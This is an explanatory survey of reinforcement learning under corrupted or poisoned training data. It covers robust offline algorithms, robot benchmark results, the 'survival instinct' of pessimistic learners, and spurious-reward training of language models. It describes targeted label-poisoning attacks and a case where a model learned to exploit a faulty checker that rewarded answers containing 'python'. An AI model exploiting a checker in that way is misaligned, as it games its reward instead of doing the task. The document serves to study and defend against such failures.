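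False labels are even harder to detect when rewards are binary, because a false 1 looks exactly like a true one. Gaussian data at least have a known shape that outliers may disturb. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) point out in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* that data with 90% zeros and 10% ones could be clean data from a true success rate of 0.1, or could come from a success rate of 0 with 10% of the labels replaced by ones. If the statistician can't rule out 10% contamination, a valid interval must include both 0 and 0.1, however large the sample.

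There is an exception near the ends of the scale. If every label is 0 and fewer than half are contaminated, Cho and colleagues can confine the success rate to a tiny interval next to 0. Their model assumes that the labels the adversary gets to write are chosen at random. An adversary who can instead target a rare action can contaminate more than half of that action's labels with a small share of the whole dataset, as happened with the ten false successes.

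### What a learner could do with new data

An online learner could resolve the puzzle of the two actions by trying action 1 more often. If it collected 10,000 new records and split them evenly between the actions, 200 false labels could move action 1's average by only 0.04, so a true mean of 0.30 could not produce an average near 0.70. The attack works offline because the learner cannot change the dataset, in which action 1 has only 5% of the records.

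The same four researchers studied this case a few months before their offline paper, in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). In their setting, an adversary corrupts rewards and transitions in an ε-fraction of episodes during learning. Some loss of order ε is unavoidable. But they prove that if the reward corruption is bounded, natural policy gradient, a standard online method, finds a policy with loss of order √ε without knowing ε. The method needs an exploration policy that adequately covers what a good policy would do.

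Online learning does not protect against poisoned rewards if the learner stops exploring too early. Many standard bandit algorithms discard or neglect an action once its results look poor, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) notes that a little corruption can make them eliminate the best action. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this and does not need the amount of corruption as an input.

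The loss from corruption also depends on the dimension d in some online problems. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measure corruption by its total size C over K rounds and cite a lower bound on the total loss of order d√K + dC. If C is εK, the part due to corruption averages dε per round, much as in the offline case. Collecting new data therefore seems to help mainly with an unknown ε, and only up to a limit. He and colleagues prove that an algorithm can be nearly optimal on clean data and also withstand an unknown C up to about √K. Above that, any algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean data can suffer a loss proportional to K. For 10,000 rounds, √K is 100, which corresponds to 1% of the rewards being false if each false one is off by a full point. An algorithm that accepts slower learning on clean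 data may tolerate more corruption.

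## Pessimistic algorithms built to withstand false rewards

A learner that cannot collect new data can still limit the damage from false rewards if it knows roughly how many there may be. In the two-action bandit, it could subtract from each average the most that 200 false labels might have added. Robust least-squares value iteration, an algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, applies the same idea to problems with many steps and many features. For a problem with H steps it works like this:

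1. Split the records at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. Start with the last step. Give each record in its group a target, which is the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state (zero after the last step).
3. Fit the targets as a linear function of the features, using a robust regression routine whose error stays limited when a fraction ε of the records are false.
4. Subtract a penalty from each fitted value, and clip the result to the range that the remaining rewards allow.
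5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result. Use that result as the state's value when fitting the step before.

The proof uses the split to keep the next-state values independent of the records in the current regression, but practical versions of the algorithm can skip it.

Robust regression protects against extreme labels. In the clinic example, one reward of −50 was enough to rank drug B above drug A. A robust routine would give that record little influence, but it can't do the same for a false 0 or 1.

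The algorithm needs no penalty if the data cover every direction of feature space, as in the earlier example with 5,000 records of each action. Let ξ be the smallest weight the data give to any direction. In a table with one feature per state-action pair, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the data. With unlimited data and reward noise no larger than H, the loss is at most of order H³ε/ξ.

### A penalty large enough for the attack

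The regression routine gives a weaker guarantee when some directions have little data. It bounds the squared error only on average over the data, at order ε once there are many records. Zhang and colleagues turn this average bound into a penalty for each action. In a one-step table, an action with a share p of the records contributes p × (error)² to the average, so its error can be at most about √(ε/p). The penalty equals this bound up to constants, and in longer problems it is multiplied by H.

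In the bandit, action 1 had 5% of the records, action 2 had 95%, and 2% of all labels could be false. The penalties are therefore about 0.63 for action 1 and 0.15 for action 2. Without the small allowance for chance, their lower bounds are 0.07 and 0.35, so the learner picks action 2.

Inflating the rewards of a rare action no longer helps an attacker. False labels can raise the action's average reward by at most ε/p, and the penalty, √(ε/p), is at least that large whenever p is at least ε. If p is smaller than ε, the penalty exceeds 1, the full range of the rewards, so it is still larger than any increase false labels can produce.

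The penalty also protects against invented records. In the earlier example, 18 made-up recoveries among 1,000 records led an ordinary pessimistic algorithm to choose drug C, which no patient had ever taken. With ε set to 1.8%, drug C's penalty is √(0.018/0.018) = 1. This cancels its perfect average of 1 and puts it below drug A, which has a lower bound of about 0.51.

The usual argument for pessimism then limits the loss to twice the comparator's penalty, so only the comparator's coverage matters. Over H steps the penalties add up along the comparator's own path, and the loss that remains with unlimited data is of order

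H² × d × √(κε)

where d is the number of features and κ is the comparator's relative condition number. The bound holds for every comparator with a finite κ, and the algorithm does not need to know κ. It does need ε, or a tight upper bound on it.

In the bandit, this guarantees a loss of at most about 0.29 against action 2. The bound against action 1 is 1.26, which is no guarantee because it exceeds the whole reward scale.

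The penalty also fails to undo the first attack on the clinic, in which the adversary changed 8% of the records. Drugs A and B each account for half of all the records, so both get the same penalty of √(0.08/0.5) = 0.40. The penalty therefore doesn't change their ranking, and the learner prescribes drug B based on the falsified averages. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows a loss of up to 0.80 here, while the actual loss is 0.10. A robust penalty keeps the learner away from actions whose records an adversary could easily have faked, but it doesn't help the learner identify which of two equally well-covered actions has the false labels.

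This bound grows with √ε, while the lower bound grows with ε. Halving a loss of order √ε requires cutting the contamination to a quarter. An earlier online method used a penalty that equals ε/p in the tabular setting, which is smaller than √(ε/p) for any action whose share p is above ε. With linear features, though, that penalty can grow very large. Zhang and colleagues simulated both penalties on a million points in three dimensions with 1% contamination. The earlier penalty stayed close to the largest possible error while coverage was good, then rose sharply as one direction became rare. Theirs was looser at first but stayed bounded. They think a rate linear in ε probably requires a new penalty.

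### Giving uncertain records less weight

Ye and colleagues get a linear rate by changing the regression itself. Their adversary has a total budget ζ for distorting rewards and next states. In ordinary least squares, such an adversary can add an amount of order ζ to the summed squared error of the fit, which makes the error itself grow like √ζ. So they divide each record's squared error by a number σ², where

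σ² = max(1, u/α)

Here u is the record's uncertainty and α is a setting. With linear features, 1/u² is roughly the number of records that point in the same direction, so a record with few neighbours has a high u and counts for less. Because the uncertainties and the weights depend on each other, the algorithm starts with every σ at 1 and recomputes until no σ² more than doubles in a round.

In a plain table, all n records of an action get the same weight, so the weighting changes the penalty but not the action's average. Up to constants and logarithms, the penalty works out to the larger of 1/√n, which allows for chance, and ζ/n, which allows for corruption. For action 1, with 500 records and ζ = 200, ζ/n is 0.40, the largest shift in the average that 200 false labels can cause. The weights matter more in models where records share parameters, because they stop a few false rewards in a thinly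 covered region from distorting estimates elsewhere.

With n episodes, the part of the loss due to corruption is of order ζ/(nc), where the constant c measures how well the data cover the feature space. For well-spread linear features, c is about 1/d, so this part is of order dζ/n, which matches the lower bound. If ζ grows no faster than √n, corruption does not change the order of the loss.

One version of the theorem needs the data to cover only the optimal policy, but its coverage coefficient includes the weights, which depend on ζ. To get the clean rate, Ye and colleagues assume that the data can distinguish any two candidate value functions wherever they differ, which amounts to full coverage. Zhang and colleagues already had a rate linear in ε for linear problems under full coverage, so the main gain is that the new result extends to nonlinear value functions.

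The theory sets α in proportion to 1/ζ, so choosing α requires knowing the budget ζ. When the budget is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest α of order 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. This is enough for budgets up to about √n, but a budget equal to 2% of the episodes exceeds that level once n is above 2,500.

### What the robot experiments test

For their experiments, Ye and colleagues adapted an existing method called MSG, which trains an ensemble of Q-networks and ranks actions by the networks' average estimate minus a multiple of their disagreement. Their version, UWMSG, uses ten networks and also gives less weight to records on which the networks disagree. Ye and colleagues compared it with MSG and two other ensemble methods, EDAC and SAC-N, on D4RL data. The table gives average returns under false rewards over ten training runs, as raw sums of reward, not scores on the 0-to-100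 scale.

| Dataset | False rewards | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 20% replaced by random numbers from −30 to 30 | 7,300 | 4,340 | 7,128 | 7,358 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 30% replaced by random numbers from −30 to 30 | 2,190 | 539 | −4 | −4 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 20% replaced by random numbers from −30 to 30 | 2,021 | 1,600 | 108 | 179 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 20% multiplied by −3 | 1,017 | 243 | −127 | −56 |
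| Walker2d, medium-replay | 20% multiplied by −3 | 1,433 | 606 | 61 | 10 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 10% multiplied by −5 | 751 | 651 | 29 | 112 |

Weighting raised the average return from 1,084 to 2,213 across all the tests, including six more with false next states. But Ye and colleagues tuned the strength of the weighting separately for each robot and attack, and someone who has only the poisoned records has no clean simulator in which to compare settings.

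The size of an attack predicts its damage poorly. By the paper's rough estimate, the random attack on HalfCheetah had ten times the budget of the sign-reversing attack, yet UWMSG's return was seven times higher under the random attack.

Random corruption is a weak test because the best policy can still be learned from the data. Replacing 20% of the rewards with numbers that average zero makes the average recorded reward for any state and action 0.8 times the true one. Scaling every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so a learner that averaged over enough similar records would still find it.

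The same is true of the attack that the paper calls adversarial, since it also picks its records at random. The average becomes 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 times the true reward on HalfCheetah, and 0.4 times on Hopper. The differences between average rewards are much smaller, but their order stays the same. The clinic's falsifier reversed the ranking by changing only drug A's records. None of these experiments includes a reward attack targeted in that way.

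### Which standard algorithms hold up

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of algorithms. They used the medium-replay data for the same three robots and corrupted 30% of the records, again chosen at random. One attack replaced rewards with random numbers from −30 to 30, a range they chose because small random changes did little harm. The other reversed the sign of the reward. By the arithmetic above, the average recorded reward is 0.7 times the true one under the first attack and 0.4 times under the second.

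Averaging their scores for the three robots gives the following, on the 0-to-100 scale:

| Algorithm | How it uses the data | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies recorded actions and ignores rewards | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | Maximises a low estimate from an ensemble | 15.2 | 39.6 |
| MSG | Maximises a low estimate from an ensemble | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Conservative Q-learning | Lowers the values of unseen actions | 57.6 | 38.3 |
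| Sparse Q-learning | Imitates recorded actions, favouring high values | 42.6 | 59.6 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Imitates recorded actions, favouring high values | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Robust IQL | Implicit Q-learning with three changes | 70.5 | 65.0 |

The two ensemble methods, which most resemble value iteration with a penalty, did badly under both attacks. Implicit Q-learning was the steadiest of the standard methods that use rewards. Conservative Q-learning did about as well under random rewards, but its average under reversed rewards is misleading because it scored −1.7 on HalfCheetah and 67.0 on Walker2d. Each result is the mean of only four training runs, and some vary widely. Three of the methods scored higher under reversed rewards, supposedly the harder attack, probably because reversing a reward usually changes it much less than replacing it with a number as large as 30.

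Yang and colleagues traced the robustness of implicit Q-learning to its last stage, in which the policy imitates recorded actions. When they kept its way of estimating values but trained the policy to maximise those values directly, corrupting 10% of each part of the records brought scores almost to zero. Direct maximisation exploits whatever errors the false data have created in the value estimates, while imitation only lets the policy shift weight among recorded actions.

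They also prove a bound on the damage, of order √(ζ/N) for N records, and the learner does not have to know ζ. The bound compares implicit Q-learning on corrupted data with implicit Q-learning on clean data, not with the best policy, so it does not contradict the theorem that no learner can adapt to an unknown attack.

The policy that the method imitates gives each action a probability proportional to its share of the data times the exponential of its estimated advantage. The proof fixes the multiplier on the advantage at 1. In the bandit, action 1 has 5% of the records and an apparent lead of 0.20, so it gets a probability of about 6%. The policy is stable here because it hardly uses the rewards, so its expected loss is only 0.01 if the labels are false but 0.19 if they are true.

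The bound is also too loose to explain the scores. Its corruption term has a factor of 2/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 at the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, while no policy's value can exceed 100 times the largest reward. Even with perfect coverage, the bound is uninformative unless ζ/N is below 0.000025.

Robust IQL changes IQL in three ways. It rescales the states. It replaces the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors and so limits the influence of any one extreme target. It also trains three or five Q-functions and uses a low quantile of their estimates, so that records on which they disagree count for less.

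The benefit is mostly against false next states. On Walker2d, the score under random next-state corruption rose from 17.7 to 78.2, while the average gain under random rewards was about 11 points. Yang and colleagues found that false next states occasionally produce enormous targets, which the Huber loss handles well, while false rewards barely change the distribution of targets. Their guarantee for the Huber loss assumes errors that average zero, which a deliberate falsifier would avoid. Disagreement among Q-functions can also miss deliberate falsification. It identifies randomly corrupted records because they conflict with similar records, but false labels that all favour the same action may not conflict with the records around them.

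### Learned models and very many features

The same weighting works for a learner that first builds a model of how the environment moves from state to state. Ye, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, fit this model by maximum likelihood, giving less weight to uncertain records. They keep every model that fits the weighted data nearly as well as the best one, and choose the policy whose worst value among those models is highest. With n episodes, total corruption C and a coverage constant c, corruption adds a loss of order CH/(nc). They also prove a lower bound that matches this up to the factor H.

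This result offers no direct protection against reward poisoning, because it assumes that the learner knows the true rewards and that the adversary distorts only the transitions. It also assumes that the adversary never produces a next state that could not really occur.

If C is unknown, the learner can set a tolerance in advance. In online learning, the loss then provably depends on the tolerance as long as C stays below it, but the guarantee disappears if C exceeds it. Tuning the same setting offline reportedly gives a similar result.

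Bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are useless when there are more features than records, as there often are with deep networks. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features matter and that the learner doesn't know which. The adversary can rewrite a fraction ε of the trajectories in full.

A penalty for each state-action pair is now too large. To be valid, it has to allow for every set of 2s features that might contain the error, and the worst set differs from pair to pair. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, any fixed set of 2s features contains s ones on average, but the worst set for each pair nearly always contains 2s ones. The penalties therefore add up to far more than any single set would require. This breaks the usual proof for value iteration, though it doesn't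 prove that the algorithm must fail.

Their solution is an actor-critic method, which alternates between improving a policy (the actor) and evaluating it (the critic). The critic computes the lowest starting value of the current policy that is consistent with the robust regression. Only this one number has to be an underestimate, because the method fixes the policy before evaluating it. Value iteration needs an underestimate everywhere because it chooses actions after computing the values, so it tends to choose actions where the penalty was too small.

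When the data cover only the optimal policy, the remaining loss is of order H³√(κsε), which no longer grows with d. Achieving this bound requires a regression routine that is too slow for large problems. A fast routine replaces √ε with the fourth root of ε, which raises that factor from 0.14 to 0.38 at 2% contamination. Even with the fast routine, Tran and colleagues know of no fast way to carry out the critic's search in general.

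### Newer work and a comparison

More recent papers mostly extend the experiments to other kinds of corruption. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) adds a training method that searches for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. With random noise in the states, this method raised Robust IQL's score on HalfCheetah from 26 to 34. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) applies the attacks of Yang and colleagues to learners that start offline and then collect new data, which may also be corrupted.

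*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method did best at every noise level on a task with a robot arm and a cube, but led only at 40% on a maze task. The robot really took the random actions, so the rewards are still correct. For preference data, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* fits its reward model only to the comparisons that agree best with that model, and again needs ε as an input.

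The table compares the methods that have a guarantee. The last column gives the part of the loss due to corruption, omitting constants and logarithms. More data will not reduce this part if the corrupted share of the data stays fixed.

| Method | What the adversary may change | Coverage required | What the learner must know | Loss due to corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration, no penalty | A fraction ε of records | Every feature direction, at least ξ | Nothing, unless the regression routine needs ε | H³ε/ξ |
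| Robust value iteration with penalty | A fraction ε of records | The comparator, with condition number κ | ε | H²d√(κε) |
| Uncertainty weighting | Rewards and next states, up to a total of ζ | The whole space, with constant c | ζ | ζ/(nc), or dζ/n for well-spread linear features |
| Weighted model learning | Next states only, up to a total of C | The whole space, with constant c | C and the true rewards | CH/(nc) |
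| Sparse actor-critic, slow regression | A fraction ε of trajectories | The optimal policy, on sparse directions | ε and s | H³√(κsε) |
| Sparse actor-critic, fast regression | A fraction ε of trajectories | The optimal policy, on sparse directions | ε and s | H³√(κs) × ε^(1/4) |
| Implicit Q-learning | Any part of a record, up to a total of ζ | The policies it imitates on clean and on corrupted data, with ratio at most M | Nothing | √(Mζ/N)/(1 − γ)², relative to the same method on clean data |

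## Good behaviour from entirely wrong rewards

The guarantees in the last section are useless when every label may be false, but some standard algorithms can still learn good behaviour from the right kind of data. Li and colleagues took the D4RL records of Hopper, a one-legged robot, and relabelled every step in one of three ways: with zero, with a random number between 0 and 1, or with the negative of the true reward. On the medium dataset, where the recorded runs average 44, a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC scored 94 with zeros, 92 with random numbers and 91.5 with negated rewards, compared with 85 with the true rewards. Plain imitation of the records scored 53, so copying can't be the whole explanation.

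### The constraint inside pessimism

In problems with many steps, a pessimistic algorithm gives low values to actions the data don't support, and value estimation carries those low values back to earlier steps. Even an action with plenty of records therefore gets a low value if it tends to lead, some steps later, to a state with no records. Li and colleagues call the resulting tendency to choose behaviour that can stay within the data for a long time a "survival instinct".

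Let c(s, a) be 1 if a pair lies outside the support and 0 if it lies inside. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

maximise the expected sum of labelled rewards, subject to the expected sum of c being zero

False labels can change what the learner maximises, but not the constraint.

The proof uses the fact that many reward functions agree with the labels on state-action pairs in the data's support but differ outside it. A pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these functions at once, provided their rewards don't fall below some large negative value −R. One of them subtracts a penalty λ for every step outside the support, so a policy can do well under a large λ only if it rarely leaves the support. How pessimistic the learner has to be depends on how much extra labelled reward a policy could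 collect by leaving the support slightly.

Li and colleagues show that ATAC and several other algorithms, including the penalised value iteration of Rashidinejad and colleagues, have this property. Their proofs do not cover implicit Q-learning or conservative Q-learning.

### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the behaviour available there is good. To measure this, take a class of possible wrong rewards and solve the constrained problem for each of them, choosing the truly worst solution whenever there is a tie. Let g be the largest true loss, compared with the best policy, that any reward in the class produces. The data are then 1/g-positively biased with respect to that class. (The full definition also covers approximate solutions, and lets the loss grow in proportion to the approximation error.)

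In the clinic, a policy that stays within the support prescribes drug A or drug B. If the class includes rewards that favour B, then g is 0.10, the difference between the true recovery rates, and the data are 10-positively biased. If nobody had recovered on drug B, g would be 0.70. If the records came only from an optimal policy, a policy could stay within the data only by behaving optimally, so g would be zero and the bias infinite.

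The main theorem assumes that the data cover the best policy and have a positive bias, and that the learner is pessimistic enough. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the policy learned from any labels in the class has a true loss of at most g plus an error. The error shrinks as the dataset grows and the pessimism increases, and it also bounds the probability that the policy leaves the data's support. Li and colleagues call offline RL "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the labels are right or the data have a positive bias.

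The theorem holds no matter how many labels are false. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof that no learner can adapt to an unknown attack, because their environments contain a well-supported action that is bad. In the bandit with true means of 0.30 and 0.50, g is 0.20, exactly the amount a deceived learner loses.

### A route through lava

An example in the paper shows how the bias can arise from mostly bad data. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. Its true reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The dataset holds 100 copies of an episode that follows the best route and 400 copies of one that runs into the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there until the episode ends.

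An imitator that takes the most common action in each state walks into the lava and gets a return of −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration (Jin, Yang and Wang) gets the best possible return, 0.92, whether the reward labels are true, zero, random or negated.

The data contain no record of what happens after the agent touches lava, so the algorithm gives that state a very low value. It then works backwards and gives a low value to the moves that lead there. With negated labels, touching the lava appears to earn a reward of 1, but the penalty for what follows is larger. Only the route to the key has 20 steps of recorded behaviour.

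The protection depends on when the recording stopped. If it had continued for all 20 steps after the agent touched lava, both routes would have lasted equally long, and negated labels would have sent the agent into the lava.

### Which robot datasets give protection

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are the practical methods described earlier, and the decision transformer is a sequence model that predicts actions from past events and a desired return. The table shows ATAC's scores on eight of the fifteen D4RL datasets, each averaged over ten training runs.

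| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, expert | 108.5 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
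| HalfCheetah, medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

Hopper and Walker2d episodes end when the robot falls, so in most of their datasets the longer episodes also have higher scores. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. It is especially strong in Hopper's medium data, where the score is almost proportional to the episode's length. A robot that learns only to stay close to the data therefore also learns to keep running. Expert data protect against wrong rewards differently, because they contain little except good behaviour.

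The medium-replay data are more varied and include many ways to stay upright, some of them useless. With negated rewards, PSPI's Hopper stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps in every run but scored only 31. The bonus for staying upright would earn roughly that score on its own, so the robot had apparently learned to stay upright without running.

HalfCheetah cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps, so episode length does not show how well it runs. Its medium-expert dataset resembles the clinic, with many records of mediocre running and equally many of excellent running. Under negated labels, ATAC, PSPI and conservative Q-learning all scored between 41 and 42.4, close to the medium records' score of 40.7. The constraint kept them within the data, where they favoured the worse half because of the false labels.

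More varied data can therefore weaken the protection. Adding expert records to HalfCheetah's medium data raises ATAC's score from 51 to 92 if the labels are true but does not change it if they are negated. On Hopper, using the medium-replay data instead of the medium data raises the score by 17 points with true labels and lowers it by 43 with negated ones. Li and colleagues point out that this contradicts the usual advice to make datasets as exploratory as possible. The robust algorithms also work best with wide coverage, whereas the survival instinct protects best when the data leave few choices. The best dataset therefore depends on whether a trainer expects a few false labels or mostly false ones.

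### Falls, goals and other details of the records

Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning did much worse on several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, but the false labels were not always the cause. On Walker2d's medium data, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the original records and 2.0 with zero rewards. However, in every relabelled Hopper and Walker2d dataset, Li and colleagues had also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls. When they deleted those transitions but kept the true rewards, conservative Q-learning scored 2.1. They suspect that its training becomes unstable without any marked endings.

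Deleting the falls can also make wrong rewards look better than they are. On Hopper's random data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the original records and 22.6 with zero rewards and the falls deleted. With true rewards and the falls deleted, it scored 18.8, so most of the apparent benefit came from the deletion.

Li and colleagues removed the falls from the data because marking an episode as finished implicitly adds a state where the robot can remain forever, so falling would count as staying within the data's support. Under negated rewards, falling would even look attractive, since it would end a series of negative labels. Someone who wanted this protection against poisoned labels would have to edit the records in the same way, which would require reliable markers of where the falls are.

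Li and colleagues had to make a similar choice for Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each of 15 tasks, they recorded 10 episodes from a scripted controller and 100 from a noisy version of it. They ended an episode when the arm reached its goal and marked that ending so that success counted as an episode of unlimited length. The original environment runs every episode for 500 steps, and they note that data collected that way would generally have no positive bias.

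With the marked endings, ATAC inserted a peg into a hole in 82% of tests after training on true rewards and 92% after training on negated ones, against 58% for imitation. Success rates for pushing an object were lower, at 48% with true rewards, 27% with negated ones and 19% for imitation. Imitation did better than ATAC at opening a drawer, succeeding in 88% of tests, compared with 72% for ATAC with true rewards and 35% with rewards of zero.

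The same reasoning gives a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on reward labels. If the data contain only safe states and a safe policy can stay among them, a pessimistic learner will mostly stay safe. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark that records a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. One of these, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 tasks, compared with 7 for the best specialised method on each task. But the filter relies on the cost labels, which an adversary could also falsify.

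### How far the result covers an attacker

Positive data bias is defined by the worst reward in a class, so the theorem applies to an attacker who chooses from that class. The experiments are less reassuring about such an attacker, because nobody optimised the three wrong rewards against the learner.

Zero rewards are a mild test in practice, because every policy that stays within the data scores the same and a real algorithm usually learns one that isn't the worst. Negated rewards are harsher, since maximising them means minimising the true reward. If a learner solved the constrained problem exactly, no other labels could produce a lower true return. Real learners only approximate the solution, so other false labels may exist that lower the true return further. An attacker may also want a particular behaviour rather than a low return, as the falsifier in the clinic did. Optimised attacks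 on the same robots, covered in a later section, test these cases better.

Li and colleagues also chose the degree of pessimism by measuring true performance in the simulator, which a victim with only the poisoned records couldn't do. For each dataset and kind of label, they tried up to four combinations of settings for every algorithm except the decision transformer, and kept the one that performed best. On Hopper's medium data, they set ATAC's setting to 100 for zero rewards and 1 for negated ones.

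Their proposed estimate of a dataset's bias has the same drawback. It divides the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. Taking 100 as the best achievable score, the estimate is about 12 for Hopper's medium data and about 1.9 for its medium-replay data. Computing it requires the true returns, and three wrong rewards can't cover everything an attacker might try.

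The bias can also be harmful. If the data mostly contain bad behaviour, the survival instinct keeps the learner close to that behaviour even when the labels are right. Li and colleagues warn that, for this reason, relabelling may fail to correct social prejudices in a dataset.

### Language models that improve under random rewards

A similar-looking result has appeared in language models trained on mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with several others and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model answered 49.4% of the questions on the MATH-500 test correctly.

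| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct final answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were the model's own most common answers to problems it got wrong. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to correct, and that rewarding them therefore still encouraged mostly sound reasoning.

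A reward assigned by coin toss contains no information about which answers are right. Shao and colleagues trace its effect to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers included code, although it could not run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with any of the spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Simply making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points.

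Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each problem, GRPO compares the rewards of a group of answers with the group's average, so random rewards raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a fixed proportion in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.80 can gain 0.16, while a token with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. They argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs still improved by chance.

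This differs from the survival instinct. The learner in Hopper trained on a fixed dataset and was penalised for leaving it, which ruled out behaviour that would end in a fall. The language model wrote new answers throughout training, and GRPO's clipping only limited the size of each update, without estimating which answers the data supported. (A KL penalty restrains the model in another way, which the next section examines.) Both outcomes depend on good behaviour being common before the labels matter, but a dataset's positive bias doesn't show how a language model tends to behave.

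The habits that spurious rewards strengthen vary between models. These rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right only 21% of the time when it used code and 40% when it didn't, so strengthening this habit would lower its accuracy.

Later work disputes the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found evidence that Qwen's training data included MATH-500 problems, in which case random rewards may have helped the model recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that it holds responsible for a switch from reasoning to memorised answers. The original results offer some support for the memorisation account. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed accuracy by only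 −0.4 to 4.5 points.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that neither clipping nor leaked test problems fully explains the gains from random rewards. They derive bounds on the effect of clipping and conclude that it makes the model's answers less varied but provides no useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which leaked Qwen test problems cannot explain. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes reduced accuracy. It is therefore still unsettled why random rewards sometimes help and which models benefit.

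*Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), suggests that the harm from reward errors depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger a false reward. Random errors mostly slow learning. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards, though one Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped. Errors that a model can exploit do far more damage. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, described in the survey, the checker for some arithmetic tasks wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound.

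## What a limit on departure from the reference policy guarantees

The survival instinct protects a learner only if its data meet certain conditions. A limit on how far a policy may depart from a reference policy gives a different kind of protection, which holds for any reward labels because the proof does not depend on them.

Suppose the learned policy π gives no answer more than C times its probability under the reference policy π₀. Let h(y) be the harm that answer y does, which is never negative. Then

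Σ π(y) h(y) ≤ C × Σ π₀(y) h(y)

so the average harm is at most C times the reference's. A falsifier can choose which answers gain probability, but none can gain more than a factor of C. If the reference explains how to make a poison once in a million answers and C is 10, the learned policy does so at most once in 100,000.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a policy with such a cap, called a quantiliser. It ranks the reference's answers by labelled reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, so C is 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a 0.1-quantiliser, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of its reference. No other policy with the same guarantee does better on the labelled reward.

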